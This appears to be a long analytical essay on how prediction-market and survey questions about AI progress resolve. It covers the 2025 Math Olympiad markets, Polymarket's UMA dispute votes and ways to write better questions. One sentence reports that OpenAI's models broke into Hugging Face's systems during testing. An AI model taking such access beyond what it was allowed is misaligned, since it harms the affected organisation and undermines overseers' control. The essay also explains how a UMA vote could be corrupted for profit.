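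Other markets about the same contest had different rules. The Mathematical Olympiad option in Manifold's multi-part market *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved Yes by 22 July. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* resolved No a week later, because OpenAI and Google had both used unreleased systems. Its creator had required public access to stop information about the problems from reaching the model, and later wondered whether it would have been better to ask when the AI wrote its solutions. The requirement ruled out both companies' systems, even though neither company had been accused of seeing the problems early.

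Polymarket had a contract on the same subject with $1 million in trading. Its opening sentence said it would resolve Yes if "any AI" got a gold medal, but the rules then named the IMO Grand Challenge and another prize competition as the resolution sources, so the outcome depended on whether either of them showed that an AI had won. In the last trades on Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, Yes cost a tenth of a cent. Traders were evidently almost certain that the July results, though widely reported in the field, would not count.

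| Question | What the AI had to do beyond scoring gold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, option for this Olympiad | Nothing further of importance | Yes |
| Manifold, publicly accessible AI | Be open to the public before the contest | No |
| Polymarket | Win according to one of two prize competitions | Yes shares at 0.1 cents |

Before the contest, a trader commented under Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* that the chance of gold was 30% on real-money markets but 70% on Manifold. Another trader guessed that different rules explained the gap, which seems likely. Someone who saw only the 30% could have concluded that traders with money at stake were sceptical about AI mathematics.

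A narrower argument arose under Manifold's question *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*. Researchers had got strong answers from an already published model by adding software around it, a technique called scaffolding. One trader, who admitted to having a stake in the answer, argued that this should disqualify the work unless somebody had announced the scaffolding before the contest. The trader also found a footnote saying that the researchers had given the model small hints on two problems. Whether the "model" had won gold therefore depended on how much of the added software counted as part of it, and the same problem arises with the two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

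The person resolving a question can also defer to someone else. In Manifold's *Will an AI get bronze or silver on any International Math Olympiad*, the creator said he would probably defer to any opinion Christiano or Yudkowsky expressed. Forecasters then had to predict whether he would defer and what the two men would say about a medal their bet had not covered.

Even if nobody had disputed a Yes resolution, readers would have learned less from it than the excitement suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. With a different set of problems, the same systems could have missed gold or scored well above the gold cutoff. Christiano had worried about this from the start. He thought a system that was good only at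 the more mechanical kinds of problem could win gold in 10 to 20% of years.

### How Polymarket's oracle reaches a ruling

A question on Polymarket's optimistic oracle goes to a vote of UMA token holders only after two disputes. Proposing or disputing an answer requires a bond, and the first dispute resets the question so that somebody can propose an answer again. In a vote, token holders can choose Yes, No, an even split, or that it is too early to answer, which leaves the question open. Voters have to stake their tokens, which locks them up and puts some of them at risk, and a person with more tokens has more votes. Truthcoin, a design from 2014, would instead have put every outcome to a vote, according to Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*.

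Proposals are seldom disputed. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructed the oracle's history from public blockchain records and counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, a rate of 1%. Most disputes may not concern the meaning of the rules. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the observed challenges were to proposals submitted too early. If the same was true of Nechepurenko's disputes, fewer than one proposal in 200 led to an argument about what had happened or what the words meant.

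The dispute rate leaves out questions whose rules changed before anyone could dispute an answer. Polymarket can publish a clarification that tells voters how to read a contract, and Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications among about 185,000 questions. When he matched them to requests for an answer, he found that in 83% of the matches, the clarification came after the request was created but before anyone proposed an answer. People were often already trading by then, so they were also betting on what the company might add to the rules. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification* reports complaints that outsiders know little about who writes these clarifications or how, and that the company should leave controversial cases to UMA.

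Voters also have a reason to back the answer they expect to win, because the losing side forfeits some of its tokens to the winners. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* compares this to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges win by picking the face that the other judges will pick. Someone who thinks No is correct but expects Yes to win is better off voting Yes. The hope is that voters will converge on the correct answer because it is the obvious one. Token holders also want people to keep trusting the oracle, because their tokens lose value if Polymarket replaces it.

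These incentives make a large majority hard to interpret. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end hostilities, and traders disagreed about whether it was the "permanent" peace deal that a $345 million contract required. The memorandum committed both sides to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. According to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), 99% of the voting power backed Yes. Nearly every voter may have found the case for Yes convincing, but a much more even split of opinion could have produced the same figure if voters could tell which side was ahead.

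A few large holders can decide such a vote. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem* cites a Bloomberg report that nine cryptocurrency wallets control more than half of the tokens used in dispute votes. A trader who lost on the peace deal counted seven holders with more than half of the votes in a dispute with 565 participants. The trader also found at least three wallets that had bet on Yes and voted for it, which UMA's rules allow, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт*. A losing trader has a motive to find wrongdoing, but the count is close to Bloomberg's. The views of nine wallet owners therefore matter more to a forecast than those of the several hundred other voters.

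Liu and colleagues explain how somebody could profit by corrupting a vote. When an outcome looks settled, a million shares in the losing side might cost one cent each, or $10,000 in total, and they would pay $1 million if the vote went the wrong way. Nobody can appeal a UMA vote, so whatever the voters choose becomes the answer. Their example is a $7 million contract from March 2025 on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. No qualifying agreement existed, but somebody proposed Yes, somebody else challenged it, and the voters upheld the Yes.

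Earlier rulings also influence voters, but don't bind them. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit. When he wore a dark jacket to the Pope's funeral, most news organisations avoided the word "suit", and the oracle's voters ruled that it wasn't one. Later the press began to use the word for similar outfits. Voters then had to choose between following their earlier ruling and following the media consensus that the rules relied on, and they changed sides several times before settling on No.

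### The rescue in Iran

On 3 April 2026, American special forces flew into Iran to rescue a crew member of a downed F-15E fighter. Polymarket had a contract, which eventually drew $269 million, on whether US forces would "enter Iran" by 30 April. Somebody proposed resolving it Yes, and others disputed this. According to a post on the trading forum NexusFi, the rules counted special forces who deliberately entered Iranian territory for an operational purpose, whether military or humanitarian, but not pilots who had been shot down. The voters ruled that the rescue team had entered Iran, and the contract resolved Yes on 9 April.

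This seems right on the wording. But Jan Czarnocki, a Swiss lawyer who had bet on No, told the Wall Street Journal that the contract was meant to assess the odds of "serious military intervention", according to The Week's *Amid US-Iran stalemate, $269 million question divides Polymarket* (2026). Many people who looked at the price probably wanted to know those odds too. A brief rescue satisfied the rules but was little evidence of whether an invasion was coming.

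*Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) uses this contract as an example of a market that misjudged a ruling. In Nechepurenko's data, the price opened at 25%, averaged 26% on the day of the rescue and fell to 0.2% by 8 April, just before the contract resolved Yes. He concludes that traders recognised the operation but decided it didn't count.

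Reports from the time give nearly opposite prices. *U.S. F-15E Incident in Iran Raises Speculation on Military Involvement* (Miller, 2026) gives a Yes price of 66% on 3 April, and *U.S. Rescue Mission in Iran Elevates Market Predictions for Ground Troops* (Miller, 2026) gives 86% two days later. The NexusFi post gives 99.9% during the dispute.

| Date | Price in Nechepurenko's data | 100% minus that price | Yes price reported at the time |
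|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 3 April | 33.5% | 66.5% | 66% |
| 5 April | 1.5% (daily average) | 98.5% | 86% |
| During the dispute | 0.2% (8 April) | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The prices of a Yes share and a No share add up to about a dollar, so the most likely explanation is that Nechepurenko's data contain the price of No. The 5 April figures fit less well, but one is an average over a day when the price was moving fast. It would also be strange for Yes shares to cost a fifth of a cent while a proposal to resolve the contract as Yes was awaiting a vote, since anyone could have bought them for a possible 500-fold return. If this is right, traders predicted the ruling almost perfectly, and the voters surprised only people like Czarnocki who relied on the contract's apparent purpose.

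The correction also affects Nechepurenko's measure of how much traders knew in advance. His "information leakage score" is the fraction of a price's total movement that took place before the event became public:

score = (price just before the event − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

He calculates (0.335 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or +0.11, a mild drift towards the right answer. If each price is subtracted from 1, the result is (0.665 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75), or −0.34. Traders had been moving away from Yes until the plane came down, as one might expect if nobody knew it would come down.

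Miller's second headline shows how reading such a price literally can mislead. It presents the rise from 62% to 86% as a change in "predictions for ground troops", but the rescue was over by then, and traders mainly still had to predict whether it would count.

### Separating the event from the ruling

Before an event, a price mixes a forecast of what will happen with a forecast of how somebody will rule. Let c be the chance of an outcome that clearly satisfies the rules, g the chance of an outcome that people could argue about, and q the chance of a Yes ruling in an arguable case. Then

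P(Yes) = c + g × q

The 45% on the Olympiad market in July 2025 could have come from a trader who gave a clear gold medal a 30% chance and an arguable one 25%, and who expected Christiano or Yudkowsky to accept an arguable one 60% of the time (0.30 + 0.25 × 0.6). Another trader could have given a clear medal 40% and an arguable one 25%, but expected acceptance only 20% of the time (0.40 + 0.25 × 0.2). Both would pay the same price, although the second is more optimistic about AI mathematics and less optimistic that an arguable medal would be accepted.

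Once everyone agrees on the facts and disputes only their meaning, c is zero, g is one, and the price is q. Trading on Polymarket continues during a dispute. Dina (2026) explains in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that people who bought shares in the peace deal at that stage were betting on the vote.

Researchers who look for skilled traders also have trouble separating skill at predicting events from skill at predicting how a question will be resolved. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, discusses a test by Gomez-Cram and colleagues that keeps an account's choice of events, bet sizes and timing but randomises whether it bought or sold, 10,000 times. The test classifies an account as skilled if its real profit is higher than in at least 95% of these random histories, and about 3% of accounts qualified.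 Neither the test nor the leakage score can show whether someone was good at predicting wars or good at predicting how UMA's voters would read the word "enter". Nechepurenko knows of no measure that can, and wonders whether the two skills can be separated at all.

He adds that the test would classify the people who bought No in the Iran case as "unskilled losers", although they were responding sensibly to an ambiguous rule. This overstates the problem a little, because the test covers only accounts that have traded in at least ten events, and one bad ruling would rarely decide the label. But someone who regularly bets on the spirit of contracts could well be labelled unskilled even if they judge world affairs well.

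Vague wording makes the mixture worse. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) tried to classify 32 markets with documented suspicions of insider trading by the kind of event that resolved them. It could not classify 14 of them because terms such as "strikes" or "out" of office could refer to several different events. "Achieves", "releases" and "announces" are similarly ambiguous in questions about AI. By contrast, a leaderboard contract with written tie-break rules leaves a resolver little to interpret.

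Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is less troubled. In early 2026 he gave his impression that disputed resolutions had been "handled as well as possible". As far as he could tell, the oracle had really broken down only in the case of the Ukrainian mineral deal, and the other disputes were legitimate disagreements. With thousands of markets resolving every month, he thinks a few well-judged bets are almost bound to lose on a technicality.

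The 1% dispute rate supports him, and so does the Iran rescue, where the ruling followed the written rules and most traders expected it. The ruling on the peace deal, which came after he wrote, is harder to defend, given what "permanent" normally means. A fair judge makes q easier to estimate, but even if every ruling were perfect, the price would still include a forecast of the decision until the judge ruled. Christiano explained his criteria with unusual care, and traders who read them still had to guess what Yudkowsky would say.

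For most AI contracts, g is probably small enough to ignore, but it may be larger than c for the contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027. If Greg Brockman makes another remark like the one at the Astra launch, somebody could propose Yes, and after two disputes UMA's voters would have to decide whether a company president's personal opinion is an announcement. Their past votes are a limited guide. They took a broad view of what counted in both Iran cases but a narrow view in the case of Zelensky's jacket, and they answered the question about the mineral deal differently in February and March. A trader trying to improve on the market price would benefit from finding out how the nine largest wallets voted each time.

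## What the cases share, and whether better questions help

In all six cases, forecasters could do well by studying something other than what AI systems can do, but readers could still learn a good deal about the technology from some of the forecasts. The last column of the table is a judgement. The two columns before it include both outcomes that have happened and ones that easily could.

| Case | Target capability | What forecasters had to predict | How Yes could occur without it | How No could occur with it | What readers could still learn |
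|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark records | Skill at a kind of task, such as mathematics | Who would test a system and publish in time | A developer tunes a model to the benchmark | The paper comes out after the deadline | A lot over several years, little about one date |
| Leaderboard markets | Which company has the most able model | Voters' tastes, the version of the table, listings | Voters prefer a weaker model's style | The best model is not open to the public | Which companies are near the front, not how good their models are |
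| Release dates | A more capable new model | Launch plans and product names | A minor update carries the right name | The company holds the model back | Little beyond what the developer had announced |
| Developers' declarations | AGI, or a dangerous skill | What executives would say, and how cautious the company would be | The company seeks publicity, or applies a label as a precaution | The company avoids the word | Very little about AGI, more about dangerous skills |
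| Evaluators' measurements | The length of job that AI can do alone | Which models METR would test, on which tasks, and how it would treat cheating | The tasks happen to suit the model | No usable number appears in time | The direction of progress and its rough pace |
| Disputed rulings | Gold-medal mathematics | How a person or a vote would read the rules | The resolver accepts a doubtful result | The rules exclude unreleased systems | A fair amount before the event, almost nothing during a dispute |

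Questions about benchmark records and time horizons tracked capability best, mainly because AI improved so much over several years that a late paper or an odd scoring rule could not hide the improvement. Suppose the date a capability arrives has a standard deviation of 24 months, and the delay between its arrival and the question's resolution has a standard deviation of 4 months. If the two are independent, their variances add, and the capability accounts for 24² / (24² + 4²), or 97%, of the variance in the resolution date. Once a laboratory is clearly close and the standard deviation of the arrival date has fallen to one month, the capability's share is 1² / (1² + 4²), or about 6%.

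The same question can therefore start out informative about AI and end up being about a launch schedule. Unfortunately, traders seem to prefer short deadlines. By mid-August the nearest contract on the Astra ladder had drawn about six times as much trading as the furthest.

### Clearer rules solve only one of the problems

OpenAI had already published results from the model when Polymarket opened the Astra ladder. A reader who is already certain that a capability exists can't learn more about whether it exists from a release date, however careful the rules are. Asking the question earlier would help, as would asking how good the model will be.

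*Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, unintentionally gives an example. It recommends the question "Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent determination by May 2027?" because the deadline is in the text. ASL-4 is one of the levels in Anthropic's safety policy. The question is clear, but Anthropic will settle it by making or not making a statement about itself.

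A measure can also stop tracking the capability, as METR's old tasks did once models could complete most of them. Forecasters may then predict the measure perfectly but miss further progress in the capability. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is meant to estimate the probability of this sort of failure. When Metaculus's question about the first general AI system resolves, the Manifold market's creator will decide whether that system deserves to be called AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that it would not. The market is tiny and uses play money, so this estimate deserves little weight.

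A question can also resolve No when the capability exists. The creator of another Manifold question, *In what year will we have AGI?*, was asked about AI that could in principle count as AGI but that nobody had packaged to meet the criteria. He was inclined to wait until a system explicitly met them.

Clearer rules help when the ruling is uncertain. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) points out that this uncertainty is part of the price, though casual readers cannot see it. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) relates the risk of a dispute to how a contract is written. Its measures include how many contingencies the rules cover (such as a postponement, a tie or an unavailable source), how readable they are, and whether the public can check the named source. These measures are sensible, but a contract on what OpenAI announces could do well on all of them and still not track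 the underlying capability.

### Is it a flaw at all?

Forecasters can fairly reply that they answered the question. Metaculus tells them that it specifies questions carefully so that everyone knows beforehand which outcomes count. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training AI forecasters, similarly includes a prompt with the warning that "a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero however sound the reasoning".

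Forecasters seem right to predict how the question will resolve. A forecaster who moved a probability partway towards what the author probably meant would get a worse score and leave readers with a number that answered neither question. The fault lies with the question, or with readers who treat the answer as a measurement of AI. How serious the fault is varies. Gil argues in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* that predicting a proxy is fine if it provides substantial information about the thing people care about.

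However, a good score doesn't show that the forecasts were useful for this purpose. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that when researchers gave GPT-4.5 the market price along with each question, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and it submitted the price unchanged in 26 of 122 cases. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in how AI forecasts compare, but the finding comes from the benchmark's managers. A model that copies a price also copies whatever traders believed about launch plans and tie-breaks.

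Forecasters and markets can also seem more accurate than they are because many questions resolve No. Fan and colleagues found that 74% of settled Yes/No markets on Polymarket did so. Polymarket has reported that prices a month before resolution were on the correct side of 50% in 90.4% of markets, but a market on an event that never happens passes this test if its price is below 50% at that point. For geopolitical events that did happen, prices one day earlier were on the correct side only 56% of the time. AI questions that require a test, a publication and a release will often resolve No too, so someone who habitually forecasts No could build a good record on them without knowing much about AI.

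Another defence is that release and publication matter in their own right. A software company planning next year's product needs to know when it can buy a model, because a capability that stays inside a laboratory cannot help its customers. A contract that resolves on release therefore tracks what the company needs to know. A regulator worried about dangerous systems also needs to know about unreleased capabilities, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, with no customer involved.

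Leaderboard contracts are harder to defend on practical grounds. In the magazine Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus reviewed 6,797 prediction markets that looked potentially useful. He thought that markets on global risks were serving real readers, but could not imagine anyone using a "best AI" contract to choose an AI supplier or a regulation. He now runs FutureSearch, which competes with these markets, but he had expected better of them, having set up Google's current internal prediction market. He also judged that Arena is not a credible measure. That is fair for decisions that depend on getting hard tasks right, but perhaps too sweeping, because Arena does measure what voters prefer.

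### Which question people answer

If many forecasters ignore the exact resolution criteria and answer the general question, their forecasts may be more informative about capability than one would expect from the rules. Metaculus users have argued for years about whether this happens with the site's AGI questions. Some expect forecasters to weigh the exact criteria heavily, while others suspect that people mostly forecast their own idea of AGI.

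The best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). A 2025 survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute reported this predicted share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. The pseudonymous blogger titotal explains the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

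At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading the question in the same way. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and it didn't end with a reminder of what respondents were being asked. The institute had already dropped another question, on students' use of AI, because so many respondents had misinterpreted it. Nobody knows how many of the experts made Mathers's mistake, but if the people who wrote the report could confuse the two questions, many respondents probably did too.

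Some forecasters care about the rules. An entrant in a 2026 forecasting contest on Astral Codex Ten asked where to find the criteria for a question about a hit song created by AI, because the probability could be anywhere from 5% to 80% depending on how the judges defined one. By contrast, the traders who bet on GPT-5 in August 2025 did so after reading the wrong version of Arena's table.

The effect of careless forecasters depends on how a platform combines forecasts. In the question with two conditions from the beginning, the capability was 80% likely but a Yes was only 20% likely. If a quarter of the crowd ignores the publication requirement and answers 80%, while the rest answer 20%, the average forecast is 35%. The median stays at 20% until half the crowd makes the mistake. In a market, careful traders can profit from the careless ones and push the price back towards the chance of a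 Yes under the question's exact terms, as they did with GPT-5.

Profit is an imperfect corrective, though. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60% whose Yes shares trade at 50 cents. A forecaster who says 90% is further from the truth than the market, but would make an average of 10 cents on each Yes share they bought.

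On this evidence, a market price mostly reflects a question's exact resolution criteria, at least when enough money is at stake for somebody to read them. An expert survey is more likely to mix forecasts of how the question will resolve with forecasts of the capability itself, and readers cannot separate the two afterwards.

### Letting experts decide

The 2019 question database contained a proposed fix, in a question that asked whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a set of high school mathematics problems by 2021. The question would resolve Yes if there was a credible report of such a score, or if a council of experts judged it 95% likely that somebody could build such a model "were a sufficiently competent lab to try". The experts could also accept a result on another benchmark if they were 95% confident that it was equally impressive. The database lists the question's robustness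 as high.

In the question with two conditions, a report appeared only 25% of the time when the capability existed. Suppose that an expert clause raises P(Yes | capability) to 0.9. The experts then have to recognise the capability in most of the cases where nobody reports it:

0.25 + 0.75 × c = 0.9, so c ≈ 0.87

If the experts never say Yes by mistake, P(Yes) rises from 20% to 72%, and a No becomes strong evidence against the capability. The table also includes cases where the experts sometimes rule Yes when the capability is absent. The last column uses the same measure of information as before, in which complete certainty about the capability would be worth 0.72 bits.

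| Rule | P(Yes) | Belief in the capability after Yes | Belief after No | Information about the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 20% | 100% | 75% | 0.07 bits |
| Expert clause, no false Yes | 72% | 100% | 29% | 0.48 bits |
| Expert clause, 10% false Yes | 74% | 97% | 31% | 0.36 bits |
| Expert clause, 30% false Yes | 78% | 92% | 36% | 0.21 bits |

Even the worst of these councils makes the question about three times as informative as it was. This estimate depends mostly on the assumption that experts can recognise 87% of capabilities that nobody has demonstrated. That is plausible for Othello, because the methods had already worked on harder games, but much less plausible for the MATH record in 2022, which surprised both Steinhardt and the crowd. A council of similar people, asked the day before Google announced Minerva, would probably not have been 95% sure that a competent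 laboratory could reach 50.3%, so it would have ruled No on a capability that Google already had.

Expert judgement therefore brings back the problem of predicting the resolver. A forecaster who knew in June 2022 that most experts doubted language models' mathematical ability could have correctly predicted the council's No while being wrong about that ability. The 95% threshold adds to the difficulty, because experts who think a capability is 90% likely should still rule No. Forecasters have to estimate what a laboratory could build, how confident the experts will be, and how literally the experts will apply the threshold.

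The same group also announced a standing body, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, whose volunteers would rule on such questions for any forecasting project. A standing council can keep a public record of its verdicts, which would make later ones easier to predict from the facts. The organisers suggested choosing at random which members vote on each question. Forecasters would then gain less from studying one member's opinions, though they would still have to estimate the group's. The organisers also stated the most important condition, which is that forecasting the underlying event should take less effort and fewer resources than forecasting the evaluators' opinion of it.

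Volunteers also have to be available when a question falls due, which may be many years later, and institutions with far more at stake than a forecasting council have not lasted. OpenAI and Microsoft's plan for an expert panel on AGI lasted six months. Even a willing arbiter may not be confident in the answer. Gil describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a cultured animal product for under $100 by the end of 2021. The judge ruled on the bet but was still not certain the decision was correct.

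The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad is the closest thing to a field test of whether better questions help. Manifold's main market, which either of two informed people could resolve, tracked the capability much better than Polymarket's contract, which relied on two prize competitions. But it helped that Christiano had publicly explained how he would rule, and that the result was strong.

### Forecasting what a panel will think

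The LEAP question about rapid progress is the best recent example of both the appeal and the drawback of forecasting evaluators' later judgement. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but the institute can count how many panelists choose "rapid" and score today's forecasts against that count.

The cost is that the answer mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. Let r be the chance of rapid progress, h the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress had been rapid, and f the share that would choose it otherwise. The expected share is

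r × h + (1 − r) × f

With r at 23%, h at 90% and f at 20%, the answer is 36%. These are the same numbers as in titotal's example, with shares of the panel in place of the chance that the panel picks "rapid" as a group. The institute scores answers by squared error, which makes the expected share the best answer. If the institute used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because progress is probably not rapid.

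Running the formula backwards gives a more worrying result. Suppose an expert understood the question perfectly, had the same opinion of the panel, and answered 23%. That expert's probability of rapid progress would be (0.23 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or about 4%. If the expert instead thought that 10% of the panel would get it wrong either way, the probability would be about 16%. It would be 23% only if the expert trusted the panel completely.

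According to titotal, the institute argues that it needs questions it can score and that a panel deserves more trust than any one member. Ezra Karger of the institute gives the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his peers will say produces a more useful answer, and an accuracy score rewards him for it. This is an advantage, but titotal replies that one question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of his colleagues. Somebody who answers 50% may believe that rapid progress has a 50% chance and the panel is reliable, or that the panel answers at random.

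The proposed fix is to ask three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" most often, and what share of the panel would choose it if progress were rapid. Nobody could score answers to the first question, and the already long survey would get longer. Still, the institute already includes some subjective questions, and the first question is the one most readers wanted answered.

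### Questions conditional on a test

If a question is voided when nobody runs the test, forecasters don't have to predict whether anyone will. In the two-condition example, suppose the chance of a test is 25% whether or not the system has the capability, and the testers will publish failures as well as successes. An honest forecast of "if someone runs the test, will the system pass?" is then 80%, the same as the forecaster's probability that the system has the capability. Readers get that number right away, even if the question is later voided.

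The outcome provides less information. It settles the matter completely when the test takes place, but that happens only 25% of the time, so the average is 0.18 bits. This is more than twice what the original question provided but well below what a good expert clause provides. The figure also depends on testers reporting failures, and researchers whose system fails a benchmark often have little reason to write it up. A question writer with a budget could raise the 25% by paying for the test.

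As with the METR staff's forecasts of time horizons, the condition introduces a bias if the strongest models are the hardest to measure. Voided questions also waste forecasters' time and tie up traders' money.

Conditional questions can link events instead of tests. McCaslin and colleagues asked experts to draw up "conditional trees" of questions that would shift their beliefs about the risk from AI. A Metaculus series then took the four most informative questions and paired each with the study's main question, whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Forecasters can say how each near-term answer would change their estimate, but they will wait a long time for a score. More generally, according to Asterisk, the people who use forecasts have not adopted conditional questions, and those who make them face serious technical barriers.

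### Several measures of one capability

If one test may never take place, a question writer can ask about five. Suppose each independently has a 25% chance of producing a report if the capability exists. The chance that none of the five produces a report despite a real capability is 0.75⁵, or 24%. A forecaster who starts out 80% confident that the capability exists would drop to 75% after a single No, and to 49% after five.

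LEAP has tried grouping questions in this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a set of forecasting questions about one mechanism, the use of AI to speed up AI research. The questions range from research itself to technology companies' valuations and hiring. Metaculus has also combined questions into an index. The index's author gives each question a weight and decides whether a Yes raises or lowers the index.

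The weights are a matter of judgement, and it is often wrong to assume the questions are independent. If one company delays one model, all five tests may go unreported. Five questions that share a leaderboard or an evaluator provide little more information than one. The best set would cover different organisations and kinds of evidence, but it would take more work to write and forecast.

Somebody also has to choose questions worth asking. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, tested whether language models could do this for 293 Polymarket questions. Given recent news, a model proposed a smaller question that would resolve within 30 days and should shift beliefs about the main one. They define the value of a question as the expected fall in uncertainty,

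VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

where p is the current belief in the main event, p₁ and p₀ are the beliefs after a Yes and after a No, and q is the chance of a Yes. H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty behind the bits in the tables. Since only one of the two answers ever happens, they estimated the average value from how far the market price moved around the time each small question resolved. A question that nobody could resolve scored zero.

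More capable models proposed better questions, but even the best three (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4) only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing. Automatic question writing therefore does not yet help much.

CruxBench can identify questions that matter to traders, but it cannot detect whether the main question tracks the capability. Dai and colleagues measure how informative a small question is by the main question's price, which reflects how the main question will resolve. If the main question were whether OpenAI will announce AGI, a small question about who will speak at the next press briefing could score very well.

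### Separate numbers and published reasoning

A forecaster can also give separate probabilities for the capability and its publication. A reader learns far more from "80% that it will exist, and 25% that we would hear about it if it did" than from "20%". The forecaster can check that the two figures multiplied together agree with the market, and a reader who disagrees about publication can replace that figure and keep the other.

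Polymarket came close to offering this for Astra by listing a contract on the model's exam score alongside its contracts on the release date. Traders could have used it to forecast capability separately from the launch date, but few did. A research organisation could pay forecasters to answer the capability question, but it would have to accept that some of their forecasts may never be scored for accuracy.

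When forecasters publish their reasoning, readers can separate what they expect of the capability from how they expect the question to resolve. Steinhardt published his reasoning with his July 2022 forecasts, so a year later he could check the steps as well as the final numbers. More recently, Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* laid out the reasoning behind forecasts on LEAP questions about self-driving cars and about when AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

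Reading forecasters' reasons is also a quick way to test a question. FutureSearch advises its customers to read the explanations that its AI forecasters write. If these are mostly about what the question means rather than what will happen, the criteria are too loose. The same check works for trivial pathways. If every explanation for a mathematics question discusses conference deadlines, the author should probably rewrite the question.

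Competition makes this remedy harder to apply. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argue that Metaculus tournaments discourage people from sharing information, because the prizes go to those who finish ahead of the others. They argue that such prizes also encourage entrants to distort their probabilities to improve their chance of a top place. A trader in a prediction market has even less reason to explain a bet before making it. An organiser who wants the reasoning will probably have to pay for it separately, and explanations take far longer to read than a market price.
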